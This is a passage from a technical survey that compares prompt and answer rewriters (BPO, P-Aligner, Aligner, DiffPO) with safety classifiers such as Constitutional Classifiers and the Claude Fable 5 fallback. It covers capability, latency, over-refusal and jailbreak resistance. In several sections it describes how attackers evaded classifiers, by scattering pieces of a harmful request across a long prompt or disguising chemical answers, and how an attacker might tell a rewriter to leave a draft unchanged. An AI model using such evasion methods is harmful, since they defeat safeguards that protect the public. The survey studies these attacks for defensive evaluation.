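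GPT-4 compared answers with and without BPO on four sets of requests. Answers with BPO won 22.0 percentage points more often than they lost for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 10.1 points more often for GPT-4. On the small model Vicuna-7B, BPO beat one alignment training method, PPO, by 13.8 points and roughly tied with another, DPO. Adding BPO to the DPO-trained model gained another 12.8 points.

P-Aligner, a 3-billion-parameter rewriter from Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *P-Aligner*, learned from a more systematic search:

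1. GPT-4 edits a request according to one of a fixed list of principles, such as adding background, improving the tone or asking the model to decline offensive content.
2. Llama-3.1-8B writes three answers to the edited request, and a reward model scores how well they answer the original one.
3. A tree search tries further edits on the most promising versions, for up to 20 steps.
4. After 10,000 such searches, DPO trains P-Aligner to prefer the best version of each request to the worst.

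On 80 varied questions, GPT-4-turbo's answers beat GPT-4o's 10% of the time with the original prompts, 21% with BPO and 50% with P-Aligner. These win rates probably overstate the improvement. With the original prompts, GPT-4-turbo won at most 10% of comparisons on any of the four test sets, while Gemma-2-SimPO, a much smaller open model, won 55% to 75%. The judge was probably rewarding style or detail, and several of P-Aligner's principles are about adding detail.

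The gains also depend on how bad the prompts are. Song and colleagues report an average gain over BPO of 28.35 points on GPT-4-turbo. The gains on the four benchmarks with published win rates average 35.1 points, so if the overall figure covers all five benchmarks, the gain on the fifth, ArenaHard, was only about 1 point. They suggest that ArenaHard's prompts are already clear and specific, which leaves little to improve.

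### When the rewriter changes the question

A rewritten request may no longer match what the user asked. Cheng and colleagues found that BPO sometimes narrowed a general question to specific topics, dropped context or contradicted the original instruction. When a user asked for a summary, it tended to alter the passage to be summarized as well as the instruction. They report that BPO improved answers to mathematics questions, but also say that it seems not to have learned how to rewrite those questions usefully.

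One of their examples begins with a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. After two passes through BPO, the question is specifically about the length of the war and the Holocaust. After five, it includes a confused clause about how the Holocaust could have been prevented. The judges found that answers on this test set kept improving through four passes, so a rising win rate doesn't mean that the rewriter has preserved the question.

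Smaller rewriters seem to make more mistakes. *RePro* (2026), which rewrites maths problems to create new benchmarks, checks each new version with a proof assistant. On primary-school problems, 88% of attempts passed with Qwen3-MAX as the rewriter, 69% with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 59% with the 8-billion one. A failed check doesn't always mean the problem changed, but only the rewriter varied, so it explains the gap. BPO and P-Aligner, at 7 and 3 billion parameters, have no such check.

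For most of BPO's training data, Cheng and colleagues told ChatGPT to rewrite any unsafe prompt as a harmless one on the same topic. If BPO treats a legitimate question about poisons as unsafe, the user may instead get an answer about storing chemicals safely. This has much the same effect as a wrongful refusal, but a test that counts refusals would miss it.

### Correcting a finished answer

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, put the rewriter after the main model. Aligner reads the user's request x and the draft answer y₀, then writes a corrected answer y_c. Its training minimises

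−average of log μ(y_c | y₀, x)

where μ is the probability that Aligner gives to the corrected answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the draft added to the prompt. The main model's weights don't appear in the formula, so the same Aligner can correct many different models. Ji and colleagues first trained it to copy answers unchanged, then to correct them, which worked better than teaching correction from the start.

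They tested versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The paper gives two different figures for the 7-billion version's average gain in helpfulness, 68.9% and 21.9%. The 68.9% figure matches the average of its results for empathy (82.5%) and dialogue summaries (55.2%), and the 21.9% figure matches its average helpfulness gain on two sets of harmful questions. Its gain in harmlessness was 23.8%.

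All these percentages are wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons. A 21.9% gain could mean that the corrected answer won about 61% of the time and lost about 39%, not that answers became 21.9% better. Some results were negative. On one set of harmful questions, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner's corrections to Llama-2-70B-chat's answers scored −6.6% on helpfulness.

Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner with training the model itself on the same data. Alpaca-7B with Aligner beat an RLHF-trained Alpaca-7B by 24.4 points on helpfulness and 21.9 on harmlessness. It beat a DPO-trained version by 49.1 points on helpfulness and tied with it on harmlessness. These are strong results, but Alpaca-7B is an old, weak model, so a 7-billion-parameter rewriter had plenty to fix.

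### How long the user waits

Aligner can't start until the draft is complete. Suppose the main model takes s₁ seconds to start and then writes an n-token draft at v₁ tokens per second. The rewriter takes s₂ seconds to start and writes m tokens at v₂ tokens per second. Then

wait for the first word = s₁ + n/v₁ + s₂

wait for the whole answer = s₁ + n/v₁ + s₂ + m/v₂

A main model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 10 seconds to draft a 500-token answer. If the main model and the rewriter each take 0.2 seconds to start, the user sees the first word after 0.2 + 10 + 0.2 = 10.4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds without a rewriter. If the rewriter writes 150 tokens per second and the corrected answer is also 500 tokens long, the answer is complete 13.7 seconds after the request.

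| Set-up, with the speeds above | First word | End of answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 0.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Prompt rewriter, writing a 50-token request | 0.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Answer rewriter, after the full draft | 10.4 s | 13.7 s |
| Answer rewriter, one 25-token sentence at a time | 0.9 s | 15.6 s |

The whole answer takes only about a third longer with Aligner, but the wait for the first word is about 50 times as long. Only the longer total time would affect a program that needs the full answer before it can act. A chatbot user would lose streaming, the display of words as the model writes them. Showing the draft in the meantime would restore streaming, but it would also show the user whatever Aligner was about to remove.

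A prompt rewriter delays the answer only briefly, and the answer can still be streamed. Song and colleagues measured a delay of 108 milliseconds for P-Aligner, compared with 5,300 milliseconds for running the search with GPT-4 on each request. Writing a 50-token request in 108 milliseconds would require generating more than 460 tokens per second, so the figure is probably an average over many requests processed together. Song and colleagues also found that the relative overhead was largest for small batches.

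### Stream Aligner

Correcting one sentence at a time restores most of the streaming. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Stream Aligner*, which was developed at the same institute as Aligner. The main model drafts a sentence, the rewriter corrects it, and the main model continues from the corrected text. Lou and colleagues found that the first word took ten times as long to appear with Aligner as with Stream Aligner, close to the ratio in the table.

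Sentence-by-sentence correction needs many more hand-offs between the two models. A 500-token answer with 25-token sentences needs 40 hand-offs, and the table assumes that each hand-off after the first two takes 0.05 seconds. At 0.2 seconds each, the answer would take over 21 seconds. Lou and colleagues nevertheless measured 20% less time per token with sentence-by-sentence correction than with Aligner. They attribute this to the faster small model writing more of the text. They did not compare either rewriter with an unmodified model.

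With an 8-billion-parameter rewriter, Stream Aligner raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on competition mathematics by 11.3%. A 2-billion-parameter rewriter raised it by 6.1% in nearly half the time. On the stronger Llama3-70B-Instruct, the 8-billion-parameter rewriter raised accuracy by 3.5%, and a 70-billion-parameter one did little better until it had made more than 15 rounds of corrections.

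In a separate comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Stream Aligner gained 5.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lost 0.5% and DPO gained 0.3%. However, Lou and colleagues used only the three easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, and they trained the rewriter on 3,504 questions from those levels, with corrections by stronger models such as GPT-4. These results show that a small model can learn to help with a task it was trained on, but not that it will avoid reducing performance on unfamiliar tasks.

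The safety results depend on the number of correction rounds. Lou and colleagues report that the 2-billion-parameter rewriter improved Llama-2-70B-chat's helpfulness by 41.2 points and its harmlessness by 36.0. Those gains were measured after seven rounds. In six of the seven settings with fewer rounds, the answers were more harmful than the unmodified model's, by up to 32.7 points. After ten rounds, the gain in helpfulness had shrunk to 9.9 points. Lou and colleagues attribute some of the fluctuation to an unstable evaluation method.

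### Damage to answers that were already right

A rewriter can break correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. If the main model's accuracy is a, and the rewriter fixes a share f of wrong answers and breaks a share b of right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · b

Suppose the rewriter fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 3% of right ones. A model with 50% accuracy gains 8.5 points, while a model with 90% accuracy loses 0.7. So the same rewriter can help a weak model and harm a strong one, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate on both.

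Ji and colleagues measured how rewriting changed accuracy on coding, general knowledge and mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, GPT-4 improved by 1.89% on coding, 0.72% on general knowledge and 0.11% on mathematics, while Llama-2-7B-chat improved by 12.83% on mathematics. They attribute these results to Aligner copying answers that don't need changing. All 66 results on these tests, for the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions, are positive, which is surprisingly consistent given that the coding test has only 164 problems.

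These are net changes, so they don't show how many correct answers Aligner broke. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Lou and colleagues reports that number, and no later evaluation seems to have measured it. A developer would need this number before letting a small model edit a stronger model's code, proofs or figures, where changing one character can ruin the answer.

Experiments in which models correct themselves suggest that the risk is real. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 checked its own answers using a method called CoVe. Its score rose from 31% to 52% on graduate-level science questions, where it had been weak, but fell from 85% to 73% on mathematics and from 92% to 83% on coding. Another method, Self-Refine, barely changed the mathematics score, so a second pass doesn't always make answers worse. But the reviser in these tests was as capable as the writer, while a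 small rewriter is usually less capable than the model whose answers it revises.

Rewriting can also make the prose worse. In one of Ji and colleagues' own examples, a user is proud of building a shelf from odd parts, and Llama-2-70B-chat replies with sensible congratulations. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner keeps most of the reply but adds a rambling sentence about helping people achieve their goals.

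### Newer and stronger models

BPO and Aligner did much worse in later tests on newer models. *DiffPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared them with its own answer rewriter, which revises the whole draft in parallel instead of word by word. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Harmlessness, from a reward model |
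|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.78 | 36.8% | 0.93 |
| BPO | 6.43 | 22.4% | 0.92 |
| Aligner | 4.82 | 32.5% | 0.96 |
| DiffPO, 8 billion parameters | 7.02 | 36.4% | 0.93 |
| DiffPO, 9 billion parameters | 7.40 | 55.8% | 0.98 |
| Trained with DPO | 6.90 | 47.2% | 0.92 |

Chen and colleagues write that every method improved on the base model, but in their table Aligner made the answers slightly safer and much worse. The test may be unfair to BPO, because Chen and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens in their main experiments, and answers to prompts that ask for more detail would reach that limit more often. Song and colleagues found that BPO still helped GPT-4-turbo and Gemma-2-SimPO.

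The two versions of DiffPO show how much the rewriter's own ability matters. Chen and colleagues built the 8-billion-parameter version from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model whose answers it was correcting, and it helped only a little. The 9-billion-parameter version, built from the generally stronger Gemma 2, helped a lot. Some of that gain may come from Gemma's own ability to answer the question, in which case a developer could use Gemma alone.

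When the rewriter is weaker, the combination can do worse than the rewriter alone. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) trained Aligners with 1 and 3 billion parameters and tested them on larger models already trained with DPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for helpfulness.

| Main model and Aligner | Main model alone | With Aligner | Small model trained with DPO, alone |
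|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 1B Aligner | 69.9% | 52.1% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 14B, 3B Aligner | 72.1% | 59.1% | 61.2% |

Harmlessness fell too, by 8 points on Llama and 10 on Qwen. The paper plausibly attributes these drops to the Aligners' training, in which they learned to correct answers that people had rejected. In use, they received good answers and edited them anyway. These Aligners were trained for the paper as baselines for a competing method, and the 1-billion-parameter one was smaller than any that Ji and colleagues tested. A better-trained Aligner might have kept more of the original answers.

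The main models in these tests of rewriters date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. As main models improve, a rewriter has fewer mistakes to fix and more of its changes risk damaging good answers, so it has to improve too. That weakens the claim that a developer can train a rewriter once and attach it to any model.

### Rewriters under attack

An answer rewriter such as Aligner has an advantage over methods that act only on the first few tokens because it reads the whole answer, which may be plainly harmful even when a jailbreak hides the purpose of the request. A prompt rewriter might disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. There is little evidence for either benefit. Ji and colleagues used harmful questions, not adaptive jailbreaks, and the tests of BPO and P-Aligner mostly measured general answer quality.

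Aligner also reads the user's request, so an attacker can try to influence both models with one prompt. Ji and colleagues found that Aligner still follows instructions added to its prompt, such as one to prioritise empathy. This is useful to developers, but an attacker might exploit it by telling Aligner to leave the draft unchanged. Training a rewriter only to improve ordinary answers does not specifically teach it to ignore such instructions.

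### Entries under the seven headings

Pan and colleagues class BPO and P-Aligner as training-free, but the last row counts the work of training the rewriter.

| Heading | Rewriting with a second model, compared with alignment training |
|---|---|
| Capability | Mixed. Aligner and BPO matched or beat training on older 7-billion-parameter models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Aligner scored 4.82 on MT-Bench, against 6.90 after DPO. The share of correct answers that rewriters break is unknown. |
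| Overhead and latency | Higher. A prompt rewriter adds a fraction of a second. Aligner delays the first word until the draft is finished, about 10 seconds in the example, and Stream Aligner cuts that wait to about a tenth. |
| Over-refusal | Unknown. Aligner can add useful information to a refusal, but BPO may replace the user's question with a safer one, which refusal counts miss. |
| Scope | Narrower: limited by what the rewriter can understand and improve. BPO handles long passages badly, and Ji and colleagues leave conversations with several turns to future work. |
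| Jailbreak resistance | Unknown against adaptive attacks. |
| Brittleness | Higher: the same kind of rewriter can help one model and harm another, and Stream Aligner's safety results vary with the number of rounds. |
| Set-up cost | Usually lower for large models, and one rewriter can serve several. Ji and colleagues estimate that DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 11.25 times the resources of training the 7-billion Aligner. But Aligner needed about 50,000 corrected answers, over a quarter of them from human annotators, and P-Aligner's searches allowed up to 200,000 GPT-4 edits and 600,000 sampled answers. |

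## Safety classifiers around a deployed model

A safety classifier adds overhead by checking every request and can block harmless ones, but it can't spoil an answer the way a rewriter can. Llama Guard's overhead and its rate of blocking harmless requests both looked high in Chawla and colleagues' tests, though their set-up exaggerated the slowdown. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports much lower figures for its own classifiers.

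Anthropic puts these classifiers around models that have already had alignment training. The classifiers don't restore any ability the models lost in that training, and they add drawbacks of their own.

### Training data from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Such a jailbreak would be especially useful to a non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon, who would need help with many steps and couldn't tell good advice from bad.

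The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include obtaining restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the allowed topics include school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. Anthropic turns the list into training data as follows:

1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests on every topic in the list. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
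2. A second model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The team translates and paraphrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques to them. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. Ordinary requests and answers collected from contractors serve as further harmless examples.

The team then fine-tunes two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and classifies it once. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because the check runs during generation, users can read the answer as the model writes it. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 had already produced harmful text by the time the output classifier stopped them.

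To cover a new threat, the developer edits the list, generates new data and retrains the classifiers. The main model doesn't change.

### Three refusal rates

The paper's two best-known results, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and a 0.38% rise in refusals, come from different systems.

| System | Blocked topics | Refusals on Claude.ai | Evidence of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of attacks |
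| Improved version | Much the same | About 1.74% wrongly refused | Fewer successes than the prototype when the team replayed old attacks |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Under 5% of automated attacks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |

About 183 people actively attacked the prototype, for bounties of up to $15,000. Nobody got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused 44% of its traffic, which is too much for a commercial chatbot, and the attackers never targeted the improved versions. The table also shows that the refusal rate depends heavily on scope. The improved method wrongly refused over four times as often when it covered all four kinds of weapon.

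The 0.38% figure comes from 5,000 sampled conversations, so it represents 19 extra refusals. Chance alone could move it by almost 0.2 percentage points either way. The rate also depends partly on the thresholds Sharma and colleagues chose, which they set to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms under fixed limits on test data.

The paper also compares classifiers with safety training. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and a model with it did so about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low because many attackers had softened their questions to get past the safeguards, but the classifiers still clearly reduced harmful answers to these prompts more than safety training did.

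Partial protection can matter a lot when an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Sharma and colleagues assume a 95% chance of completing each step with an unguarded model. With classifiers, even their most successful attacker would have an average chance of 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% per step. Over 50 steps, this difference makes success (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000, times less likely. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake, so the real benefit is probably much smaller.

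### What the 23.7% measures

The reported overhead of 23.7% is an estimate of money, not of waiting time. Sharma and colleagues took average prompt and answer lengths from 1,000 real exchanges and applied Anthropic's public prices. If a prompt has N tokens and an answer has M, then

overhead = c · (N + M) / (a · N + b · M)

where c is the classifiers' price for reading a token, and a and b are the main model's prices for reading and writing one. The averages were 19,323 tokens for prompts and 607 for answers. The classifiers ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost $0.80 per million tokens read. The main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. These prices give an overhead of 23.8%, almost exactly the published figure.

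The classifiers use about 97% of their compute to read prompts, because the prompts were much longer than the answers. For a 50-token question with a 500-token answer, the same formula gives a share under 6%. The overhead is therefore highest for people who paste long documents or codebases.

### Reading the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in this design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the output classifier, which checked the answer without the prompt, did not detect the harm.

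These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%, so attackers face something like an alignment tax of their own. Cunningham and colleagues still worry that someone will find a disguise that weakens the model less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which read the prompt and then judged each part of the answer in the context of that prompt. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model now had to read the answers. The team then developed two designs that needed less compute.

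| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

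An attack counts as a serious vulnerability here if it gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 attacks on the earlier pair worked on all eight. The version with a tolerable refusal rate therefore didn't fully keep the protection that held for over 3,000 hours in the prototype.

The last system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If this system were no better than the earlier pair, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The later contests' rules also helped attackers more, which counts in the new system's favour. However, experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

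Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the first paper. Their own rerun of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so the comparison greatly overstates the improvement. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, but its main advantage is that it needs much less compute.

### A cheap check before a costly one

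The saving comes from running the expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges. If a cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check passes on a share p of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + p · c₂

In the two-classifier design, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per request (c₂ = 1), the average for the whole design is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier uses 77% of that average, so the next saving had to come from reducing its compute.

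The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations. The main model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds only a few hundred thousand operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs billions. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the average compute is 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the measured saving.

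The first check can have a high false-alarm rate, because a false alarm there leads to a second check rather than a refusal. A miss is worse, because the exchange never reaches the second classifier. If the first check misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 2% of those it receives, the system misses 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98% of harmful exchanges.

An answer can be harmless for its first hundred tokens and harmful afterwards, which makes a probe hard to train. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single unusual token couldn't stop an answer. They also gave more weight in training to the points the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it didn't learn to flag harmless openings. When the probe sends an exchange to the second classifier, the system combines the scores from both. This works better than combining two ordinary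 classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes.

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the earlier classifiers' compute, not the main model's. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the main model's compute, the new system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic had changed both the main model and the classifiers in the meantime. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 uses the same arrangement, in which a probe checks every request and a second model checks anything the probe flags.

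### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the older model.

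The classifiers were this broad because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Leike's terms, the company avoided a time-to-deployment tax by accepting more false alarms.

Some of the false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only this margin, not the dangerous material.

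The trade-off between jailbreaks and false alarms soon became clear. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things but still trained a stricter classifier. The new classifier blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

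Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Leike described this danger for companies whose customers can easily switch. Anthropic acknowledged that the broad block would frustrate people with legitimate questions about biology.

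On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% after rewriting the constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes such work as still barred, which is a little too strong, since Opus 5 would usually answer. But Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

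Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity rules in the next version, Fable 5.1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company promises about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of the drop comes from the policy change rather than a better classifier, because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. It still hands off requests for penetration testing and exploit writing.

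The current model, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards.

Fable 5 also had a drawback that doesn't fit any of the seven headings. Anthropic required all traffic, including business customers' traffic, to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It later let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without this requirement.

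### What a fallback costs, and who pays

With a fallback, the average loss of quality is the share of requests flagged times the gap between the two models:

expected loss = f · (q_main − q_fallback)

Suppose the classifiers flag 5% of harmless requests, and the main model would score 80 on those requests where the fallback model scores 60. The average loss across all harmless requests is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. If the system refused the flagged requests outright, q_fallback would be zero and the loss would be 4 points. The fallback therefore removes three quarters of the loss from false alarms in this example. The calculation leaves out harmful requests, for which the system is meant to give a worse answer.

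The gap has to come from requests that the classifiers flag, where it may be unusually large. Anthropic reports in the models' system card that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. A security researcher using Fable 5 for this work therefore lost nearly all the benefit of the new model.

Because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, they offer an unusually direct measurement of the loss:

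| Test | Mythos | Fable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding (version 5.1) | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, research tasks (version 5.2) | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 points |

Anthropic says that passing tasks to Opus models probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores. The 0.7-point difference on the science test is well within the noise, since an earlier run had a standard error of about 4 points. The larger coding difference is a real capability loss, even though the weights are identical.

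The loss falls unevenly, which averages like these don't show. Suppose 1% of all requests come from biologists, and the classifiers flag 40% of those and no others. The average flag rate is 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4%, almost the same as the 0.38% in the first Constitutional Classifiers paper. With a 20-point gap between the models, the average loss is 0.08 points over all requests but 8 points over the biologists' requests. A company looking only at the overall average would miss how much worse the product had become for biologists.

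Some evidence suggests that this pattern occurs in practice. Sharma and colleagues report that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Anthropic warns on a help page that people doing routine cybersecurity work with Fable 5 or 5.1 should expect high fallback rates.

The 85% reduction may be uneven too. Suppose 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks had been questions about symptoms or homework, and the other 15 had been about virology. Allowing all of the first group and none of the second would reduce fallbacks by 85% without helping virologists. Anthropic later described the 85% as applying to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which suggests a similar pattern.

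The 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' paper and the "less than 5% of sessions" for Fable 5 are closer than they look, because the first is a rate per request and the second is a rate per session. If a classifier flags 0.05% of requests at random, a session with 100 requests has a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of at least one flag. Real flags cluster in certain sessions, so the true figure would be lower.

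The fallback is easier to defend because an unrestricted Fable 5 is a partly hypothetical alternative. Anthropic had restricted the previous model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group because it lacked strong enough safeguards. For most people, the realistic alternative in June 2026 was no access to Fable 5, and a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than the month before.

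### Where the protection stops

Safety training changes the weights, so it takes effect wherever the model runs. A classifier is a separate component that protects the model only where someone has installed it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that exchanges with contractors had run without its biology classifiers. In a case like this, only the model's own training can stop a harmful answer as it is being written.

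Software faults can also make a wrapper fail. During the attacks on the prototype, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak because of it. Cunningham and colleagues encountered similar faults and concluded that security requires reliable infrastructure.

Safety classifiers are most useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private and runs every request itself. If the weights can be downloaded, anyone who has them can run the model without the classifier, even if the two are published together. A probe is just as easy to leave out, although it reads the model's own activations. Safety training remains in the downloaded weights, but a short round of fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it.

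Safety classifiers also protect only against the topics they are trained to recognise. A classifier for chemical weapons does not block fraud or bad medical advice, so the model itself must still be trained to avoid them.

Keeping classifiers separate from the model has an advantage, though, because a developer can change the rules for some users without training another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos. The company can give them looser rules and tighten those rules later. If refusals were built into the weights, each group of users would need its own version of the model.

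### Entries under the seven headings

| Heading | Safety classifiers, added to a model with alignment training |
|---|---|
| Capability | No loss on requests that pass. Flagged requests lose the whole gap to the fallback model, and Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on one coding test. |
| Overhead and latency | Slightly higher: an estimated 23.7% more computing cost for the first system and probably about 1% for the probe-based one. The effect on waiting time is unknown. |
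| Over-refusal | Slightly higher on average: 0.38 points in the first system, and 0.05% of live traffic flagged in the latest. Much higher for some users: at launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. |
| Scope | Narrow: only the listed topics, only where the developer runs the classifier, and no protection for downloaded weights. |
| Jailbreak resistance | Much higher on the listed topics. Automated attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, against 86% with training alone. |
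| Brittleness | Moderate: results depend on thresholds and on the wording of the rules, and software faults can let harmful text through. |
| Set-up cost | Higher: written rules, generated data, classifier training and paid attackers, then weeks of revision when the rules prove too broad. The main model needs no retraining, but a probe has to be trained for each model. |

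## The costs side by side, and when training is cheaper

The table compares reported figures for the seven cases. Each row uses one or two representative methods, and "n.m." means "not measured in the experiments."

| Method | Capability | Overhead and latency | Over-refusal | Scope | Jailbreak resistance | Brittleness | Set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples (URIAL) | MT-Bench 6.13, tuned 8.00 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 1,011 more prompt tokens; speed with caching n.m. | n.m. on base models | Second turn 5.31, tuned 7.73 | n.m. on base models | First turn 6.95, or 5.69 with mismatched answers | 3 examples |
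| Selection with a reward model | n.m. when selecting for harmlessness | N answers for best-of-N; 2.5 times the time for FaRMA | n.m. | No weighting met LARA's strictest limit on harm | 93% of harmful requests fulfilled with CARDS, 95% after PPO | Maths accuracy −5.6% to +13.1%, depending on the reward model | A reward model; 40,000 sampled answers for LARA |
| Small aligned model (AlignBeam) | GSM8K down 0.4 points, in a cheaper mode | 4.6–6.6 times the time | 11.0% to 22.3% | Several turns and other languages n.m. | 30.1% of disguised requests handled safely, tuned 62.2% | Over-refusal 41.1% or 62.8%, depending on the small model | No training for the deployer; helper's training n.m. |
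| Steering for safety | MMLU down 0–16 points | About 1% or less; 12% for BarrierSteer | Up 0.6–4 points (BarrierSteer) | Repetition up from 4% to 18% in long chats (uniform steering) | BarrierSteer stopped more attacks than Circuit Breaker's training | GSM8K 62.6 to 10.3 after doubling the strength (Ministral) | 50–128 pairs of examples; 17–70 minutes of computing for BarrierSteer |
| Steering for compliance or JSON | MMLU down 1 point, GSM8K up 2 (a similar method) | n.m. | Down 2–17 points (compliance) | Safe answers down 3 points on direct requests, 25 under jailbreaks (the similar method) | CoP's success rate up 8.5–22.5 points | Average change in attack success 3–18 points, depending on the model (other vectors) | 100–400 requests per vector |
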